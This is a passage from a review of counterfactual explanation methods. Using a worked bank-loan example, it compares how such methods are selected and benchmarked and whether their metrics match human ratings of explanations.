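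The resulting counterfactuals were widely scattered, in regions where the decision boundary had different shapes. The effect is real, but the experiment can't show how large it usually is, because it covers one instance per dataset and reports no distances. Two of the five rules ignore one of the criteria, so their counterfactuals were likely to be far apart. The Boston plot also compresses many features into two dimensions with t-SNE, which doesn't reliably preserve distances.

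The same rules can be checked by hand on the five loan candidates.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Closest to the applicant | A |
| Nearest to an approved case | D |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.2 | A |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | D |
| Closest to the applicant, if within 1 of an approved case | E |
| Nearest to an approved case, if within 1.4 of the applicant | E |

Here the two constrained rules agree with each other, and the weighted sum never agrees with them.

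### Adding the applicant's own limits

Now suppose the applicant's employer has frozen her pay. A, D and E all raise her income, so only B and C remain. B is better than C on both criteria, which makes it the best choice for her at any λ. Yet B was not on the original front, because D dominated it. If the bank had computed the front first and asked about her circumstances afterwards, it would have had no counterfactual to offer her.

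Personal limits therefore have to be applied before the counterfactuals are compared. MOC can do this because it keeps non-actionable features at their original values throughout the search, but the bank has to ask which features those are before the search starts.

Adding criteria can keep more options on the front. If the bank also counts changed features, as MOC does, B returns to the front because it changes one feature while D changes two. C stays off the front because A changes the same number of features as C and is better on both distances.

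C can still be the right answer. If the applicant can't raise her income and finds repaying debt twice as hard, as in the earlier example, B's distance from her is 4 and C's is 3, so a weighted sum picks C if λ is below 1/3. Her preference has changed the closeness criterion, so the bank would have to recalculate the front.

### Three types of diversity

Laugel and colleagues favour returning several counterfactuals and letting the user choose, because nobody can be sure which balance of criteria a user would prefer. They also support this view with user studies. They identify three types of diversity and list 33 methods, one of which, MOC, has two of these types.

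| Diversity in | What varies | Loan example | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | the balance between the same criteria | A, D and E | 4 |
| Feature values | the positions of the profiles | incomes of 52, 70 and 90 | 24 |
| Actions | which features change, or in which direction | A, B and C | 6 |

Methods produce counterfactuals with diverse feature values in several ways. Some divide the possible profiles into regions and search each one. Others repeat the search while excluding earlier counterfactuals. Still others, such as DiCE, reward distance between the counterfactuals. Ten of the 33 methods have no dedicated mechanism for diversity, and many of these rely on randomness, so their counterfactuals may be nearly identical.

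A large distance between profiles doesn't guarantee a real choice. The incomes of 52, 70 and 90 are on average 2.1 apart in MAD units, while A, B and D are 2.0 apart. By that measure the three incomes are more diverse, although all of them require the applicant to earn more. Laugel and colleagues conclude that diversity in feature values meets no clear need of the recipient, except as a substitute for diversity in actions. They make an exception for developers, who can use it to explore the decision boundary.

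Diversity in criteria has a similar weakness for the applicant, because A, D and E all require a higher income. Diversity in actions is more useful to her, because A, B and C each change a different feature. She would have a usable option whether she can't raise her income, can't repay her debt or can't wait.

If a method has to return more counterfactuals than there are distinct options, some will be redundant. In Guidotti's demonstration on a refused loan, a brute-force search returned three counterfactuals, two of which were the same.

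### Which differences can people see?

Laugel and colleagues argue that diversity helps only if people can observe it. They expect people to understand differences in user-context criteria directly. Differences in data-context criteria are harder to understand and usually invisible in the counterfactuals unless someone supplies more context.

The loan example partly supports them. The applicant can tell that D requires a raise and B doesn't, but she can't tell that D is almost identical to an approved customer, because she has never seen the bank's records.

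However, some data-context differences are visible. In Guidotti's demonstration, DiCE proposed changing the purpose of the loan to a category labelled "(vacation - does not exist?)", which an applicant could doubt without seeing the bank's records. People can often judge the plausibility of images at a glance, so *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) displays pictures from different points on a Pareto front.

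People may also notice problems that a data-context score doesn't reflect. Dandl and colleagues explained a diabetes prediction for a 48-year-old woman with 11 pregnancies and a plasma glucose value of 120. One of MOC's counterfactuals changed these values to 6.35 and 3.29. Its distance to the nearest known case was 0.05, closer than the 0.09 for the counterfactuals from Ustun and colleagues' method. Anyone can see that 6.35 pregnancies is impossible, and a doctor would know that the glucose value is too. The score is probably good because the dataset records some missing glucose readings as 0.

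The other half of the argument is weaker, because Laugel and colleagues' own classification puts causality in the user-context group. They acknowledge, when criticising weighted sums, that a person may not know which causal links a counterfactual breaks. If a new job would reset the applicant's years of employment to zero, she could not learn this from candidate A. Whether a difference is visible therefore depends on what the recipient already knows as well as on the type of data. The bank could also make a hidden difference visible by adding a sentence to D, such as "we approved someone with nearly the same profile".

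### Benchmarks from 2022 and 2024

Guidotti compared explainers on four datasets about people, covering income, loans, credit risk and reoffending. He trained a random forest and a neural network on each and explained 100 instances per classifier. The explainers included seven from existing libraries and several he implemented himself.

None of the methods achieved all the desired properties. Among the seven from libraries, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-based method and Wachter and colleagues' method stayed closest to the instance, while DiCE and a case-based explainer gave the most diverse counterfactuals. Only the case-based explainer and brute force returned a notable share of actionable counterfactuals. The case-based explainer offered the best balance between plausibility and discriminative power, but its explanations were the least stable across similar people.

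Guidotti's results are averages over datasets and classifiers, with default settings. They cover instance-only criteria, two data-context criteria and one user-context criterion, actionability. Guidotti chose the actionable features for each dataset by common sense. He left out causality because he knew of no published measure for it.

In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) ran nine explainers on each instance because no single explainer is best. This produced about 80 to 90 candidates. They removed the invalid and non-actionable ones, then the dominated ones, which cut the remaining set by another 83%. Because too many options can overwhelm people, they then selected a single counterfactual from the candidates that remained.

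The method picks the real candidate nearest to an ideal point, an imaginary candidate with the best score found for every criterion. In the loan example, if the bank rescales each criterion so that the best score on the front is 0 and the worst is 1, the ideal point is (0, 0).

| Distance to the ideal point | A (0, 1) | D (1, 0) | E (0.67, 0.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan: sum of the gaps | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | A and D tie |
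| Euclidean: straight line | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | E |
| Chebyshev: largest gap | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | E |

Users of the ideal-point method don't choose weights, but the rescaling sets them implicitly. Stępka and colleagues note that the Manhattan version is equivalent to an unweighted sum of the rescaled criteria. In this example, that is the same as a weighted sum with λ = 0.375, which explains the tie. If the bank included C when rescaling, C's poor scores would stretch the two scales by different amounts, and the Manhattan version would select D.

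Stępka and colleagues tested their approach on four datasets with a neural network. They selected counterfactuals by distance from the instance, average distance to known cases, and discriminative power, defined as the share of neighbouring cases in the new class. On the Adult income data, the Manhattan version reached a discriminative power of 0.94, compared with 0.17 for the explainer CADEX, but its counterfactuals were five times as far from the instance (1.02 compared with 0.20).

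Versions of their approach had the best average rank across seven measures on every dataset. They had selected for three of those measures, and the filter ensured a fourth, actionability, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. They also simulated users who weight the three selection criteria differently. On Adult, simulated users would prefer the ideal-point choice to the output of any single explainer under about 85% of 136 possible weightings. This suggests that the compromise would suit many preferences, if people weigh explanations in this way.

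In one of their examples, a 24-year-old worked 30 hours a week, and the method selected a counterfactual that changed only capital gains, from 0 to 17,327. The filter treated this change as actionable because the researchers had fixed only race, sex and native country. It did not check whether this person could make such a gain.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) presents the ideal-point approach again without new experiments on it. Stefanowski still sees no single best method. He writes that the approach "aligns with the human perspective" but reports no user study of it. The 2024 paper had left that question to future research.

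### Recourse Bench

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on four datasets and four types of model, in roughly 200 compatible combinations. It used up to 50 refused instances for each and measured validity, straight-line distance, number of changed features, distance to the five nearest known cases and running time. These are some of its results for a linear model on the Give Me Some Credit data, which has 20 features after encoding.

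| Method | Valid | Features changed | Distance from the instance | Distance to known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 7.72 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| CoGS | 100% | 1.00 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| FACE | 86% | 5.93 | 0.387 | 0.112 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 12.82 | 2.137 | 0.026 |

Of all the methods on this model, CFVAE, by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, produced the counterfactuals closest to the known cases and furthest from the instance. When Ahmed and colleagues tested it on the COMPAS data about reoffending, its validity was 100% on a linear model but 38% on a neural network.

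They also compared four methods that return sets of counterfactuals, using a neural network trained on German credit data. The sets with the most diverse feature values were also the furthest from the instance. DiCE had the greatest average distance both between counterfactuals (1.07) and from the instance (1.10). For the least diverse method, these averages were 0.26 and 0.23.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the methods with published settings where these existed, so the scores partly reflect the weights and thresholds the developers chose. A method that scores poorly on plausibility in the table might do better with a larger λ.

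The benchmark's main gap is in the user-context criteria. Ahmed and colleagues specify which features must not change, but they don't score actionability, and they leave causality to future work. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether CFVAE respects causal constraints, which it was designed to do.

Errors may also go unnoticed without an actionability score. Ahmed and colleagues first describe the COMPAS data as having seven encoded features, with age group, race and sex fixed, and later as having seven actionable features. Four methods changed all seven features on the linear model. If the first description is right, these methods changed features that should have stayed fixed, and none of the benchmark's scores would penalise this.

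None of these benchmarks uses limits stated by the individuals. In Budde and colleagues' simulation, individual limits sharply reduced one method's validity. A method that ranks highly when everyone can change the same features may therefore do much worse for an applicant who can change only one of them.

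## Do the criteria match what people need from an explanation?

A good benchmark score is useful only if the criteria behind it matter to the people who receive the explanations. For years, hardly any researchers checked whether they did. Verma and colleagues found no user study among the 39 papers they reviewed in 2020. In 2021, Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 methods and reported that researchers had tested 21% of them on users and had compared only 7% with another method in a user study.

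The 21% figure from Keane and colleagues (2021) is easy to misquote because it counts only papers that tested a specific method. Of the 117 papers they covered, 25 (21%) did so, while 36 (31%) contained some kind of user study. Those 25 papers account for 25% of the methods. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) gives 21% as the share of papers with any user testing, although Keane worked on both publications. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still relies on the 2021 figures, so there may be no newer count, even though the literature has grown several times over.

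Keane and colleagues list five deficits:

1. Researchers neglect users. Many of the existing studies have few participants or only compare counterfactuals with no explanation at all.
2. Researchers define plausibility in different ways and defend their definitions with computed scores instead of asking people.
3. Nobody has established how many changed features are too many. The few papers that commit to a number range from one or two up to 30.
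4. Only 22% of the methods come with a measure of coverage, meaning how often a method produces a good explanation.
5. Only 40 of the 100 papers that propose a method compare it with anything, and some of those compare only variants of their own algorithm.

Keane and colleagues knew of only one group, Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm, that had tested directly how many feature changes people prefer in an explanation. That group varied the number of features that differed and found that people did not prefer explanations with a single change. Keane and colleagues put the preferred number at two or three, while Warren and colleagues put it at three or four. A strict limit of one feature therefore looks like a mistake. In the loan example, it would remove candidate D, the only one of the original four that changes two features.

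### Closest or most plausible?

Closeness can be measured from the instance alone, while plausibility has to be measured against other data, and the two criteria often lead to different counterfactuals. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested which kind of counterfactual helps people learn how a model works. Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined whether the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, the game showed them which choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw only counterfactuals that occurred in the training data.

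Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible group to learn more. They recruited 100 people and kept 74 after quality checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group had larger packs in the last two rounds, but the difference over the whole game was not significant. The two groups rated the explanations equally useful. When asked which plants mattered, the plausible group classified 3.2 of the five correctly on average and the closest group 2.9, but this difference was not significant either.

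This supports an instance-only criterion over a data-context one, but plausibility had little chance to help in this experiment. The training data were sampled from a set in which every combination of plants was equally common, so a diet in the sample was no more natural than one outside it. Participants in the plausible group had to cope with larger changes without any benefit. In a bank's records, by contrast, some combinations of income and debt are common for good reasons. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra distance is a drawback than that plausibility has no value.

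Kuhl and colleagues suggest another reason for their result. Novices don't know what a normal alien diet is, so agreement with the data means nothing to them. Psychologists have also found that people judge an imagined event as more plausible when it resembles what really happened, so the closest counterfactual may have seemed more plausible.

### Which features people learn from

Warren and colleagues asked whether people understand some features more easily than others. They told 127 participants about an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used three continuous features (units drunk, body weight and duration of drinking) and two categorical ones (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty). Participants judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 without.

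During the first 40 cases, one group saw counterfactuals, such as how many fewer units would have kept a person under the limit. Another group saw causal explanations, which named the decisive feature, and a control group saw only the outcome. Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. The gain is small, given that half the cases were over the limit and guessing would have been right about half the time.

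The type of feature made a clearer difference. Participants judged cases about gender and stomach fullness more accurately in the second phase than in the first, but didn't improve on the continuous features. The usual distance formulas don't account for this difference, because they convert categories into numbers and treat all features alike. However, the same pattern appeared with all three kinds of explanation, so it is evidence about which features people learn rather than which counterfactuals they understand. The two categorical features also had only two values each, while duration had 60. Warren and colleagues think the number of values may matter more than the type.

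A bank might help a loan applicant by telling her to reduce her debt from "high" to "moderate", much as Bensalem and colleagues propose, but she would still need the figures to know how much to repay.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* reports two later experiments by Warren and colleagues, in which more than 330 participants again found categorical changes easier, this time compared with changes to a mix of feature types. It also cites a user study by Tominaga and colleagues (2024), in which people often didn't prefer the counterfactuals with the best closeness and sparsity.

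### Feeling helped and being helped

The explanations people prefer are not always the most useful. In the alcohol study, people found counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations but were not significantly more accurate with them. Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on an app for insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the app better, but they predicted its decisions no better than a control group and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

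*ACTER* (2024) reports a similar gap for actionability. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and its counterfactuals change the system's earlier actions. Participants rated these explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable than non-actionable ones, but they were no better at identifying or correcting the system's failures.

Diversity also needs both sorts of measurement, since a longer list of options can look more helpful and still be harder to use. In a laboratory study with 112 participants, Bove and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of showing several counterfactuals at once, measuring both objective understanding and satisfaction. This summary comes from Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*.

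### What makes an explanation satisfying

Domnich and her colleagues at the University of Tartu collected ratings on a larger scale. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with a counterfactual, and 206 people rated all 30 for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The questionnaire took 42 minutes on average, and the researchers excluded ten people whose answers looked careless.

In *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, Domnich (2025) describes how the team varied the scenarios. They generated most by applying DiCE or their own method to standard datasets. They wrote others by hand to get extreme cases, such as a rise in income from 1,000 to 1,000,000, a change of gender or an explanation with obvious steps missing.

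Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, then fitted a formula to the 5,880 sets of ratings from the remaining 196 people:

satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.08 × complexity + 0.07 × consistency + 0.02 × fairness − 0.07 × understandability

The formula accounts for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. A linear model accounted for 72% on scenarios that were not used to fit it. Without feasibility and trust, the other five qualities still account for 58%.

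"Feasibility" referred to whether the suggested actions were practical, realistic and actionable, so it supports the user-context criteria most directly. "Trust" referred to whether people believed the changes would bring about the desired outcome. No criterion in the surveys measures that belief, which depends on validity, causal links and whether the bank will keep its model. "Completeness" referred to whether the explanation was sufficient, which is in tension with sparsity. On a scale from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), the average explanation scored −0.26, so people were slightly more likely to want more detail than less.

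Feasibility is prominent partly because the satisfaction question asked how well the scenario explained how to reach a different outcome, which is a question about recourse. An auditor looking for discrimination might have given different ratings. The same person also gave all eight ratings of an explanation, and most of the ratings were correlated, so the formula isn't evidence that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied. Fairness has almost no weight in the formula, yet every scenario that people found unfair also scored low on satisfaction.

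People with machine learning experience or a medical background showed different rating patterns from the other participants. This gives some support for personalisation, although the study doesn't show what either group would need.

### Can a language model stand in for the raters?

User studies are slow and expensive, so Domnich, Välja and colleagues tested whether language models could predict whether average ratings were low, medium or high. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 reached 63% accuracy without training on the ratings, and the best versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 reached 85% after training on most of the ratings.

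The 85% is too high an estimate for new scenarios, because the training data included the same scenarios with ratings for other qualities. On six scenarios that the researchers held back completely, the best trained model reached 81% overall, but only 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust, the two qualities that best predict satisfaction. Six scenarios are too few for precise figures, and newer models may well do better.

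A more basic limit is that these models predicted what an average participant would think of somebody else's situation. If the applicant's employer has frozen her pay, an average rating of candidate A is no use to her, however accurately a model predicts it. The researchers also trained models on four individual participants and predicted 66% to 90% of their ratings, but first needed many ratings from each person.

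### Computed scores against human ratings

The Tartu study relates one set of human ratings to another, but a benchmark uses computed scores. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* directly tests whether such scores predict what people think. Liedeker and colleagues used Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method to generate counterfactuals for data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They chose 85 that varied widely on seven computed metrics, and 167 people rated them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings.

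Across all 85, six of the seven metrics, including sparsity, distance from the instance and distance to known cases, had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the combined rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The seventh, the "trust score", had a correlation of 0.31. It compares how far a counterfactual is from its new class with how far it is from the other classes, so it is a data-context measure and does not measure trust in the Tartu sense.

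The results conflicted across datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, different metrics had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52, and for heart disease there was no significant relationship. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't, the correlations suggest the opposite preferences, though the overall relationship is weak either way.

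Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five types of statistical model. Every type whose results they report predicted the ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean. The case they show in most detail is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. There, the best combination used three metrics and explained a third of the variation, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

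With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. All the counterfactuals also came from one method that aims for closeness and plausibility, so the set may lack the very bad explanations that a metric might have detected. None of the seven metrics measured actionability, which the Tartu ratings suggest matters most when people want advice. The study therefore weakens the case for using instance-only and data-context criteria instead of asking people, but it did not test the user-context criteria.

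### Starting from the purpose

A single ranking of criteria may be the wrong goal if people want different things from an explanation. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025) proposes choosing the criteria according to what the recipient wants to do. It distinguishes three purposes and specifies which properties a counterfactual must have for each.

| Purpose | Must it be plausible? | Must it be actionable? | How to measure the change |
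|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a person's action | yes | yes | few changed features, or the cost of the actions themselves |
| Understanding the system | yes | no | l1 or l2, or a distance that isolates a sensitive feature |
| Assessing vulnerability | no | no | several distances, to find different kinds of weakness |

A "no" means the property is optional. Someone testing a system for weaknesses may still learn from an actionable counterfactual, but would miss many failures by searching only for actionable ones.

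Counterfactuals that change an immutable feature can help engineers even when they are useless as advice to the applicant. Suppose the bank's model also adds 10 points for men. The applicant, a woman with a score of 28, would then get the loan if she were a man and earned 2,000 more, because 42 − 20 + 8 + 10 = 40. Candidate A requires a raise of 12,000, so comparing the two shows that being a woman lowers the score as much as having 10,000 less in income. If the bank's engineers looked only at actionable counterfactuals, they would see A, B, C and D and not learn that gender affects the score. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues use a similar pair of counterfactuals to explain why an engineer needs to see several at once.

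A vulnerability test can require implausible counterfactuals. Suppose the bank's software reads an empty debt field as zero. If the applicant leaves it blank, her score is 40 − 0 + 8 = 48 and the bank approves her. None of the three approved applicants had a debt below 8, so a range check would discard this case, although a security engineer needs to find it. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also include adversarial examples under vulnerability testing. These are tiny changes to an input, often invisible to people, that alter the prediction. Many developers of counterfactual methods try to suppress these examples.

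They argue for their proposal from examples, without a user study, and the existing evidence only partly fits it. The *ACTER* result is consistent with the proposal, since actionable explanations didn't help people diagnose failures. The alien game result fits less well. Players were trying to understand a system, a purpose for which the table lists plausibility as a requirement, yet they did better with the closest counterfactuals. The artificial data may explain this, but the requirement needs testing on a realistic task.

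The three purposes also leave out contesting a decision, one of the original aims of Wachter and colleagues. In the earlier example, candidate B is useful to the applicant contesting the wrongly recorded debt whether or not she could repay 12,000 and whether or not other customers have similar debts. A fourth row for contesting would require neither plausibility nor actionability, but it would require the counterfactual to include any feature that the bank might have recorded wrongly or should not have used.

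### Purposes and information

A counterfactual's purpose determines which criteria it should meet. Laugel and colleagues sort the criteria by the information needed to compute them. These two ways of sorting fit together closely in the loan example.

| Purpose | Information needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing vulnerability | the instance | anyone who has the file and can query the model |
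| Understanding the system | the instance and other applicants' records | the bank, or an auditor with access |
| Guiding the applicant | the instance, the records and her own limits | the bank has the records, and she knows her limits |

The criteria don't fully match what people need from an explanation. An engineer checking for bias also needs a list of sensitive features, which comes from the law or someone's judgement, not from the data. Advice for someone who plans to reapply should also allow for the model being retrained, which requires a set of possible future models.

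The division by information also depends on the purpose in one respect, because what counts as "information about the user" depends on who receives the explanation. When the bank's engineer is the recipient, the applicant's pay freeze is irrelevant, but what the engineer already knows about the model may matter a great deal.

Guidance has the strictest requirements, but the people who want it usually have the least access, a practical problem that becomes clear only when both schemes are used together. An advice service that has only the applicant's file and permission to query the model can find the closest counterfactual, but this is more useful for testing the model's vulnerabilities than for advising the applicant.
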